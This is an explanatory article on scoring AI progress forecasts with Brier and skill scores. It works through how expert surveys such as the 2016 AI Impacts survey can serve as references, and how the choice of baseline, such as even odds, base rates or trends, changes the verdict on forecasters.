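# Evaluating AI progress forecasts against expert surveys using skill scores

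## What is a skill score, and whose AI forecasts can it compare?

A skill score measures how much more or less accurate a forecast was than a reference forecast, or baseline. Meteorologists developed skill scores to judge weather forecasts, but they work for any prediction that people can later check against an outcome. They are useful for comparing predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) because forecasters disagree by decades.

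The people who make AI forecasts fall roughly into three groups. Developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, along with their leaders and employees when they speak about the future. Forecasters specialise in prediction on any subject, or work full time on predicting AI. Surveyed experts are researchers and other specialists who fill in questionnaires, and the organisers usually summarise their answers by the median.

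### How far apart the dates are

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a date it gave in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already spoken publicly about the goal in October 2025, as Antena 3 reported in *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. OpenAI defines an earlier stage, the "automated research intern", as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. The 2028 target is partly a plan, so it is not quite a prediction.

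The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects more progress, and sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the world's best human team and have no AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland, a member of the group, as moving his own median from about 2030 to 2027. He moved it mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the developer Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate.

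Surveyed experts give much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert, surveyed in April and May 2026, put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050. The survey's demanding definition requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. 2050 is the median year if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such a system exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely.

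So part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the definitions. The latest survey from the research group AI Impacts shows how much definitions can matter. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey's respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. Different definitions do not explain everything, though. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that by its own account language models mostly drafted, finds substantial disagreement even among people who share a definition, an employer and the same data.

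A reader deciding which date to believe would naturally ask whose earlier predictions came true. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five types of expert and concludes that none seems especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts to learn from, which is one reason it is hard to say more.

### What makes a forecast scoreable

A forecast is scoreable if it names an event or quantity that outsiders can observe, sets a deadline and gives a probability, all before anyone knows the outcome. For a quantity, the forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of possible values. Resolution means checking the evidence and recording what happened.

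Many well-known statements about AI fail this test. Altman has said that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars will appear "pretty soon", which can't be scored because it sets no definite deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pairs this remark with a related question, which asks for the year in which at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will first report valuations of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave a 5% chance that this will happen by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032. Anyone with access to company valuations can score the 5% forecast in January 2028.

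Outsiders sometimes make a vague prediction more precise after it is published. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplies a more exact version that events can confirm or refute, and gives it a probability of about 6%. But the outcome will test Redwood's wording, which Anthropic never agreed to. The AI Futures Project's milestone has a definition and a date, but it depends on what a company *would rather* do, which outsiders cannot easily observe.

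We cannot yet score forecasts of distant dates, so the usable evidence comes from questions with short deadlines. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first AI Impacts survey, notes that respondents expected many of the survey's milestones within ten years, so the outcomes would show how reliable individual experts were.

### From probabilities to a score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For N questions with probabilities p and outcomes o:

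Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The table below applies the formula to three invented questions. Each cell gives a probability and the resulting squared error.

| Question, with a deadline of 31 December | Outcome | Survey median | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
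|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI model pass 50% on a named benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks)? | 1 | 0.6 → 0.16 | 0.9 → 0.01 | 0.8 → 0.04 |
| Will a named developer's yearly revenue pass $50 billion? | 1 | 0.3 → 0.49 | 0.6 → 0.16 | 0.6 → 0.16 |
| Will driverless taxis run in 100 cities? | 0 | 0.1 → 0.01 | 0.2 → 0.04 | 0.8 → 0.64 |
| **Brier score (average)** | | **0.22** | **0.07** | **0.28** |

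Squaring the errors makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, the expected Brier error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q. With absolute error, someone who believes 60% has an expected error of 0.48 if they report 60%, but only 0.40 if they report 100%. Absolute error therefore encourages exaggeration, which would be a serious flaw in a field where people already accuse one another of hype.

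Two other proper scoring rules are common in this literature. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who gave that outcome zero probability receives an infinitely bad score. The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to quantities such as dates or benchmark results. It adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and the outcome over all possible values.

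### The skill score

A Brier score of 0.07 means little alone, because some questions are easy. In a desert, a forecaster who says "no rain" every day will have an excellent error score and no insight into the weather. Meteorologists therefore compared forecasts with climatology, the long-run average for the place, and counted only the improvement over it as skill. With S standing for the average error score:

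Skill score = 1 − S(forecast) / S(reference)

With the survey median in the table as the reference, Forecaster A has a skill score of 1 − 0.07/0.22, or 0.68, which means A's average error was 68% smaller than the survey's. Forecaster B scores 1 − 0.28/0.22, or −0.27, because B's average error was 27% larger. B was closer than the survey on both events that happened, but B's error on the taxi question more than cancelled that advantage. With only three questions, one confident mistake can determine whether a score is positive or negative.

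The scale stops at 1 because errors cannot fall below zero. It has no general lower limit, because the ratio of the forecaster's error to the reference's error grows as the reference improves. Against a survey with a Brier score of 0.22, the worst possible forecaster would get −3.5. Against a reference with a score of 0.01, the same forecaster would get −99, and against a perfect reference the score is undefined because the formula divides by zero. The scale is also asymmetric. If A becomes the reference, the survey's skill score is 1 − 0.22/0.07, or −2.14, even though the forecasts and outcomes haven't changed. A skill score therefore can't be interpreted unless its reference is named, and the choice of reference (a survey, a base rate, a trend line) is open to dispute.

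Skill scores are not always proper, even when the error score they are built on is. Suppose a contest pays out on skill for one question, with a reference forecast of 90%. The contest divides the forecaster's error by 0.01 if the event happens and by 0.81 if it does not, so the same error counts 81 times as much if the event happens. A forecaster who believes the probability is 50% does best by reporting about 99%. The distortion fades when the organisers average the errors over many questions before dividing. It is safer to reward forecasters on the plain error score and compute skill afterwards, for comparison only.

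Some organisations rescale the error instead of taking a ratio between forecasters. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute adopted a "Brier Index" for ForecastBench, its running test of AI systems' forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes it as a scale on which 50% equals constant coin-flip guessing and 100% equals perfect foresight. The index is easier to read than a Brier score and leaves every ranking unchanged, but it does not show whether a forecaster beat a particular group of experts.

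### How each group produces its predictions

Developers make most of their predictions in interviews, essays and company announcements. They choose the topic, the wording and the date, and they seldom attach a probability. They also know about unreleased systems, and they can work to make their predictions come true.

Superforecasters came out of a four-year forecasting competition run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered it in 2011 with a team of online volunteers. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they picked out the 2% of volunteers who consistently did best and put them to work in teams. Mellers and colleagues later found that these people predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats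 some of the best human forecasters*. The competition's questions were about geopolitics and economics, so doing well on them isn't direct evidence of skill at predicting AI.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions from large numbers of participants and combines them into a crowd forecast. Participants can revise their predictions as news arrives, which gives the crowd an advantage over a survey that people answered once. Some participants are now AI systems. Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the site's seasonal tournament for the first time.

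The AI Futures Project relies on an explicit model as well as judgment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, led its best-known work, the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The model originally extrapolated METR's "time horizon", which is the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to full automation of coding, and they add two inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, and revenue. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's earlier model did, and the 2026 updates then moved the dates earlier, so anyone scoring the group has to say which version they are testing.

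The AI Impacts surveys have had four rounds since 2016. For the latest, Portfolio reports, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The 2042 figure reflects answers given in December 2024, although the results came out in September 2026.

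The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions every month. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. The panel has more than 300 experts, including AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Forecasts from monthly questions with near deadlines can be checked much sooner than forecasts about the middle of the century from a survey run every year or two.

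LEAP also allows a clean comparison between superforecasters and experts. Both groups answer identical questions in the same weeks, so a skill score for one against the other needs no correction for easier questions or later information. Developers' public statements aren't matched to other forecasts in this way. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders say about imminent superintelligence, but this difference in expectations doesn't show who is right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares the expectations of company leaders, experts and superforecasters with 18 months of events. He is a LEAP panelist, and his comparison is informal and doesn't use skill scores. No published study appears to have scored all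 three groups on a common set of questions.

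## How are survey answers turned into a forecast that others can be scored against?

A Brier score requires a probability for each question, but AI surveys often collect dates instead. To use such a survey as a reference forecast, an analyst has to choose a day on which to check the answers, turn the dates into probabilities that each event will have happened by that day, combine the respondents' answers, decide which events happened, and compute the score. Most of these steps allow several reasonable choices, some of which change the result as much as a real difference in accuracy would.

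The 2016 AI Impacts survey illustrates these steps well because many of its forecast dates have passed and an outsider has scored it. Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 352 of them (21%) replied. The survey asked when 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, would become feasible for AI. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, so people can disagree about whether a task has met the definition. Each task went to a random subset of respondents, so each task's forecast draws on far fewer than 352 people. Only 36 answered the question about writing simple Python programs, and 24 answered the one about the computer game Starcraft.

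Some respondents gave the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the probability that each task would be feasible within ten years and within two longer periods.

### Turning dates into a probability

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the first kind of answer in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He subtracted a year because a laboratory might need that long to carry out a task that was already feasible. He then had to work out the probability respondents had given to each task becoming feasible within 5.5 years.

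For "write good Python code", the median answers were 3, 10 and 20 years, so 5.5 years falls between the 10% and 50% points. Levermore rounded down to the nearest stated probability, which gives 10%. Linear interpolation, which assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between the two points, gives more:

10% + 40% × (5.5 − 3) / (10 − 3) ≈ 24%

He judged that AI had achieved this task, so the same survey answers give a squared error of 0.81 with rounding and about 0.57 with interpolation.

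Levermore warned that rounding down makes the respondents look more conservative than they were and penalises them unfairly. That is true for Python, but not for the list as a whole, because rounding down also hides some of the respondents' overconfidence. Interpolating all 32 tasks in his table gives a Brier score of about 0.216, slightly worse than the 0.2125 from rounding down (both figures are our own arithmetic). One example is Angry Birds, a video game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The median answers for beating the best human players were 2, 4 and 6 years, which gives a forecast of 50% with rounding down and 80% with interpolation. Nobody had publicly shown an AI system doing it by 2023, so interpolation raises the squared error from 0.25 to 0.64.

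Interpolation does give a better idea than rounding of how many tasks the respondents expected to be achieved. The interpolated probabilities add up to 9.2 tasks, close to the 10 that Levermore judged achieved, while the rounded ones add up to 6.8. The respondents were nearly right about the number of tasks, but less accurate about which tasks would be achieved.

Using a straight line is an assumption, and the survey's organisers instead fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that such a curve can match two points exactly but generally not three. In one example from the 2023 survey, a respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma with curves that pass through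 all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed. The choice of curve therefore matters little when scoring the whole panel, but it could badly misrepresent individual respondents if they were scored separately.

### Combining the respondents

Levermore took the median answer at each of the three probabilities. The organisers instead averaged the respondents' fitted curves, so the combined probability for any year is the mean of everyone's probability for that year. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* this gives an even chance of the Python task after 8.2 years, whereas the median answer was 10. For a high-school history essay that would earn high grades, it gives 9.6 years instead of 7. By the median answers, 28 of the 32 tasks had at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, but by the averaged curves only 20 did. Averaging explains only part of the difference,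 because the organisers also included the people who had answered the question the other way round.

Means and medians differ because a minority of respondents expect AI much sooner than the rest. In the 2023 survey, one group estimated the chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within ten years. Adamczewski reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. If that happens by 2033, the squared error will be 0.81 for the median and 0.67 for the mean. If it does not, the median will have the smaller error, 0.01 against 0.03.

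The gap between the median and the mean can be more serious when most people consider an event practically impossible. Asked about the automation of every occupation within ten years, the median respondent gave 0%, while the mean was 6%. If the event happened, any rival forecast with a probability above 0% would beat the median forecast by an infinite margin on the logarithmic score.

Adamczewski found that, for the questions he examined, the median gives lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years. Only early years can be scored today, so the median will usually be a harder reference to beat than the mean if progress is slow and an easier one if it is fast. He prefers the median, but rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low".

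He also considered taking the geometric average of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. Forecasts of 0.1% and 10% have an ordinary average of about 5%, but averaging their odds geometrically gives about 1%. He couldn't apply this method directly to the survey because so many respondents' curves reach practically 0% or 100% that the combined forecast jumps to one extreme.

Whichever method the analyst chooses, the result is a group forecast, which tends to be more accurate than the forecast of a randomly chosen member because combining predictions often cancels out individual mistakes. A forecaster who scores worse than the survey may still be more accurate than most of the experts who answered it.

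### The survey's own score

With the probabilities fixed, the scoring takes a few lines. The table below groups the 32 tasks by their rounded forecast, using Levermore's verdicts.

| Rounded forecast | Tasks | Achieved | Squared errors added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| **All** | **32** | **10** | **6.80, or 0.21 per task** |

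The six achieved tasks in the first row produce 71% of the total error. They are writing Python code, transcribing speech, showing a filmed scene from a new angle, explaining the moves in a computer game, answering open-ended questions, and answering questions without a definite answer. The seven tasks forecast at 50% add the same amount of error whether or not they were achieved, so the verdicts on them can't affect the survey's score.

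Levermore concluded that the respondents had done fairly well, though their score of 0.21 is not far below the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. He cautioned that he counted only what companies had made public, so the true number of feasible tasks may be higher. His verdicts were also partly subjective, and he gave a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 achieved tasks. He saw no clear evidence that accuracy over five years carries over to forecasts of several decades, which most readers of the survey care about.

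### Using the survey as the reference

Using the survey as a baseline requires other forecasts of the same 32 tasks. Levermore had none, so he simulated forecasters who agree with the survey about the order of the tasks but multiply or divide all its times by a fixed factor. For example, a forecaster who expects every task 1.5 times sooner changes the survey's 3, 10 and 20 years for Python to 2, 6.7 and 13.3 years.

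The next table gives his Brier scores and the skill scores that follow from them. The last two columns use linear interpolation instead of rounding. We calculated everything except his own Brier scores.

| Forecaster | Levermore's Brier score | Skill against the survey | Brier score with interpolation | Skill against the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 | −0.38 | 0.246 | −0.14 |
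| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 | −0.14 | 0.222 | −0.03 |
| The survey | 0.21 | 0 | 0.216 | 0 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.218 | −0.01 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) | −0.29 | 0.231 | −0.07 |

On his figures, the survey comfortably beats all four, and moving its dates by a fifth in either direction clearly worsens its score. With interpolation, the survey still comes first, but its lead over the two nearest forecasters almost disappears.

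Rounding turns small shifts in dates into large shifts in probability. The survey's even-chance date for folding laundry was 5.5 years. A forecaster who expected it 20% later would put that date at 6.6 years, and rounding would cut the probability from 50% to 10%. Interpolation would cut it only to about 40%.

Some of the gap also seems to come from inconsistent scoring. Where the survey had not yet reached its 10% date, Levermore rounded its probability up to 10%, but his scores for the two later forecasters can be reproduced only by giving them 0% in the same situation. If their probabilities were also rounded up to 10%, they would score 0.23 and 0.24. The same rule gives the forecaster who expects everything 1.5 times sooner a score of about 0.25, but Levermore reports 0.29. He treated the comparison as only a slight reason to doubt estimates more than 1.5 times earlier or later than the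 survey's, and the recalculated scores weaken that reason further.

A forecaster can also differ from the survey about which tasks will come first. To test whether the respondents knew anything about the order, Levermore randomly reassigned their forecasts among the tasks once and got a Brier score of 0.31. The average over all possible reassignments is 0.27, a skill score of about −0.26 against the survey. The respondents therefore had some idea of the order, though less than his single draw suggests.

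By his reading, they also systematically underestimated how fast AI would advance in writing and coding, and overestimated how fast it would advance in games and robotics. Suppose a rival had copied the survey's rounded forecasts but raised those for Python, the two kinds of question and the history essay from 10% to 50%. By his verdicts, the rival would have been wrong to raise the essay forecast, but would still have scored about 0.17, a skill score of 0.21. We know which tasks to pick only in hindsight, but the example suggests that a forecaster could beat this survey more easily by understanding which abilities would arrive first than by being generally more optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

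### How the wording moves the reference

The two ways of asking can give different forecasts, though they would agree if people's beliefs were consistent. On the question about composing a song good enough for the US top forty, respondents who were asked for dates gave a median of 10 years for an even chance, while those who were asked about a period of 10 years gave a median probability of 27.5%. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but an analyst who wants "the experts' forecast" for the ten-year mark has two candidates, 50% and 27.5%.

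Suppose a rival forecaster had put the probability at 40%. The table shows our calculation of the rival's skill score on this one question under each wording.

| Outcome after ten years | Rival's squared error | Skill if the survey's forecast is 50% | Skill if the survey's forecast is 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 0.36 | −0.44 | 0.32 |
| Not feasible | 0.16 | 0.36 | −1.12 |

Whatever the outcome, the rival forecast scores better than one version of the survey and worse than the other. Using a single question exaggerates the size of the scores, but even averaged over many questions, the comparison will still depend on the survey's wording if one wording tends to produce later forecasts.

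Asking people for probabilities instead of dates usually produces later forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, people asked for dates gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task within 17 years, while the answers of those asked for probabilities implied 34 years. The effect is less consistent for the narrow tasks in the 2016 survey. Levermore checked ten of them and found that asking for probabilities produced later forecasts in five cases, the same forecast in three and earlier ones in two.

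The organisers give both wordings equal weight because they do not know which is more accurate. This is a reasonable compromise, but the reference forecast then depends on how many versions of the question they happened to ask. The 2016 survey's ten-year mark passed in mid-2026, so an analyst could now help settle which wording is more accurate by scoring both sets of answers on the same tasks. No one seems to have published such a test.

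The gap between the answers about every task and those about every occupation is even larger. In the 2023 round, the even-chance year was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues call this surprising because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. They mention possible causes besides the choice of word. For instance, the people asked about occupations had first considered several specific jobs, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Adamczewski treats the two as versions of the same question, pools the answers and takes medians, which gives an even chance by 2073. A rival forecast of 2060 would therefore be later than the experts' year for tasks but earlier than both the pooled year and the year for occupations.

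### Recounting the tasks

The reference score also changes when someone judges the outcomes again. Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), an earlier version of the same analysis, gave the respondents a score of 0.19. He later reversed two judgments, deciding that AI had not yet beaten the best Starcraft players but could explain its moves in computer games. The number of achieved tasks stayed at 10, but the survey's score rose to 0.21. The second reversal caused the whole increase, because the rounded forecast for Starcraft was 50%, which scores the same whether or not the task was achieved.

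Later in 2023, the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, marked 11 tasks on the list as achieved. The additional task was the history essay. Levermore had found no public example of an essay written entirely by AI that earned high marks, but Alexander counted it as done in 2023, the year of the survey's median forecast. A forecast can be right about the median date and still score badly at a check date just before it. If Levermore's table counted the essay as achieved, the essay's rounded forecast of 10% would raise the survey's Brier score to about 0.24 (our arithmetic).

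Alexander also compared events with the 2022 survey, which asked about the same 32 tasks. This time he marked only nine as achieved, leaving out speech transcription and the filmed scene. The published counts therefore range from 9 to 11, all from 2023. No newer scoring of the full list appears to exist, even though AI systems have improved a great deal since then and most of the dates by which the survey gave tasks an even chance of being achieved have now passed.

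The 2022 respondents make a much weaker reference than those of 2016. AI achieved all nine tasks earlier than their median forecasts, and for eight of them the respondents had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date. ChatGPT achieved five of them about three months after the survey closed, although the median forecasts for those five ranged from four to ten years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists writing the history essay and answering easily searched factual questions among the tasks that experts wrongly thought were years away.

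Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded suitable for a hard problem, regardless of the current date. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years, half the time that had passed. If he is right, the 2016 panel succeeded partly by luck, because "about seven years" happened to be a good answer for the essay in 2016, while a similar answer would have been bad in 2022.

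Some of the 2022 forecasts were already wrong when people made them. An AI system had beaten leading poker professionals in 2019, yet the median respondent expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. The organisers had kept such tasks so that the rounds would be comparable, and Grace and colleagues kept them again in 2023. This helps track how opinion changes, but it makes comparisons with other forecasts unfair. Anyone who used either round as a reference would first have to remove the tasks that AI had already achieved, or a rival could get a high skill score on them just by knowing that AI had achieved them.

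## Which baseline should a forecast have to beat?

Whether the experts surveyed in 2016 showed any skill depends almost entirely on the baseline they are compared with. With Levermore's rounding, their Brier score on the 32 tasks was 0.2125. The table compares that score with seven baselines that require no judgement about any particular task. The last column uses interpolated probabilities, which give the survey a score of 0.216, and the figures in brackets belong to that column. Levermore ran the single shuffle, and we calculated the skill scores.

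| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Survey's skill score | Survey's skill score with interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random probability for each task | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0% for every task ("nothing happens") | 0.3125 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| The survey's own forecasts, shuffled once among the tasks | 0.31 | 0.31 | – |
| The same, averaged over all possible shuffles | 0.267 (0.268) | 0.20 | 0.19 |
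| 50% for every task | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| The survey's average probability, 21% (29%), for every task | 0.225 (0.216) | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| The share of tasks achieved, 31%, for every task | 0.2148 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The same survey answers and outcomes can give the experts a skill score of 0.32 or −0.01, depending on the baseline, so someone who wants to praise or dismiss the experts can choose the baseline that supports their view.

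### Even odds and the base rate

Someone who knew nothing about a set of questions, including how often such events happen, might reasonably answer 50% every time, so beating that is a minimal test. "Chance" can also mean picking probabilities at random, which gives an average Brier score of 0.33, or tossing a coin and answering with complete certainty, which gives 0.5. A claim to be "better than chance" therefore needs to give the score it counts as chance. Even odds are an especially weak baseline when most questions turn out the same way. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always says 10% has a Brier score of 0.09 and a skill score of 0.64 against even odds, without distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones.

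The base rate is a harder test. If a share r of the events happens, giving every event the probability r produces a Brier score of r(1 − r), which is the best possible score for anyone who treats all the questions alike. To beat it, a forecaster has to know which events are likelier than others. The meteorologist Allan Murphy worked out in 1973 how to separate this ability from other sources of error. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, apply his formula to AI forecasting systems:

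Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

Uncertainty is r(1 − r), where r is the share of all events that happened, so it depends only on the outcomes. To calculate the other two terms, reliability and resolution, the analyst groups the forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and r. The skill score against the base rate is therefore resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty.

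In the 2016 survey, AI achieved 25% of the tasks that experts had given a 10% chance, 43% of those given 50%, and the only one given 90%, winning the World Series of Poker. That gives a resolution of 0.021 and a reliability of 0.018, so the experts' ability to distinguish more likely tasks from less likely ones barely made up for their miscalibration. About 70% of the resolution comes from the poker task. Without it, the survey's skill score against the base rate of the other 31 tasks would be −0.06.

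The shuffled forecasts also test whether the experts knew the order of the tasks, but they are too easy to beat. Shuffling assigns the survey's extreme probabilities to tasks at random, which scores worse than giving every task the same probability. Someone who didn't know the order would have no reason to vary the forecasts this way. A fairer baseline is the survey's average probability, applied to every task. Against it, the survey's skill score is only 0.05 with rounding and about zero with interpolation.

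The base rate in the table uses hindsight, since nobody in 2016 knew that AI would achieve 31% of the tasks by early 2023, and it would be harsh to condemn a forecaster for narrowly losing to it. But hindsight helped very little in this case. If someone in 2016 had guessed any rate between 17% and 45% and used it for every task, the survey's skill score against that guess would still have been below 0.10. Hindsight can also be avoided by calculating the base rate only from questions that had already resolved, as somebody has done for Metaculus.

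### Were Metaculus's AI forecasts "near chance"?

Critics called Metaculus's predictions about AI "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 for its community prediction in one of the site's AI categories. The community prediction is the median of participants' forecasts, with extra weight on recent ones. Metaculus replied that this category covered only a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207. The site's more elaborate aggregate, which gives more weight to participants with good records and moves the combined probability further from 50%, scored 0.182. Against a baseline that forecasts 50% on every question, these three Brier scores give skill scores of 0.05, 0.17 and 0.27.

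Metaculus also argued that a score of 0.207 can be respectable if the questions are hard. A forecaster who gives the correct probability p still has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse than 0.207 when p is between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus simulated outcomes for its 64 questions, assuming the community's probabilities were correct, and the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. This is a good defence against the charge that the forecasts were miscalibrated, but a weaker one against the charge that they were uninformative, because a forecaster who gives the base rate for every question is also well calibrated, and Metaculus did not compare its forecasts with a base rate.

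Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, filled this gap. For each question, he looked at the questions in the same categories that had resolved before it was published, and predicted:

(1 + number resolved "yes") / (2 + number resolved)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts at 50% and approaches the observed share of "yes" answers as cases accumulate. On the AI questions it scored 0.248, about the same as always forecasting 50%, so the past share of "yes" answers was no help. On the site's own track-record page, the community prediction scored 0.210 and the weighted aggregate 0.160, which gives skill scores of 0.15 and 0.35 against the rule. The comparison is imperfect because Grilo's rule covered 56 questions and the site's scores covered 64.

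A second mismatch is that the site averages its score over a question's whole lifetime, including the final days, when the answer is often almost known, while Grilo's rule uses only what was known on the day of publication. Grilo also scored the site's predictions a tenth of the way through each question's life. The community prediction scored 0.226 and the weighted aggregate 0.182, which give skill scores of 0.09 and 0.27 against the same rule. Early on, when a forecast is most useful, the community prediction was therefore only slightly better than this crude baseline, while the weighted aggregate was clearly better.

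Metaculus's conclusion that its forecasters did better on quantities than on yes-or-no questions is doubtful, because the skill score for quantities depends on the range of values the question writer permits. On 88 questions about quantities, the community prediction had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that treated every permitted value as equally likely, which is a skill score of 0.44. A wider range makes that baseline forecast vaguer but hardly affects an informed forecaster, so everybody's skill score rises.

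### No change and trends

The no-change forecast for a yes-or-no question is that the event won't happen. Its Brier score equals the share of events that do happen, so it beats a forecast of even odds whenever that share is below a quarter. It is therefore hard to beat on questions such as whether a parliament will pass a particular AI law by next month. It did badly on the 2016 list because AI achieved almost a third of the tasks.

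The no-change forecast for a quantity, which meteorologists call persistence, is its latest known value. Persistence is often hard to beat for tomorrow's temperature but easy to beat for next month's, for which the long-run average is a better guess. Murphy argued in a 1992 paper on standards of reference that the fair baseline is a weighted mixture of the two. Suppose a quantity fluctuates around a stable average with variance V, and successive values have a correlation of c. The long-run average then has a mean squared error of V, persistence has 2(1 − c)V, and the best mixture has (1 − c²)V. If c is 0.5, persistence and the long-run average both have an error of V, and the mixture has 0.75V. A forecaster with an error of 0.8V would then have a skill score of 0.2 against either of them alone, but −0.07 against the mixture.

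Many quantities in AI have no stable average because they keep growing, so the formula doesn't carry over directly. A forecast should still be compared with the best simple rule available, which for a growing quantity is usually a trend. For example, a measure of AI progress might stand at 100 after doubling in the past year. An expert survey predicts 140 for next year, and the outcome is 180. The no-change forecast is off by 80, the survey by 40, and a trend forecast of 200 by 20. Measured by absolute error, the survey's skill score is 0.5 against no change and −1 against the trend.

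An analyst can also calculate the trend in different ways. If the same measure had grown by only 40% a year over the previous three years, an analyst who used that longer period would have predicted 140, the same as the survey. Benchmark results also can't exceed 100%, but a rising straight line eventually does. The analyst should therefore choose the data, the period and the shape of the curve before the outcome is known.

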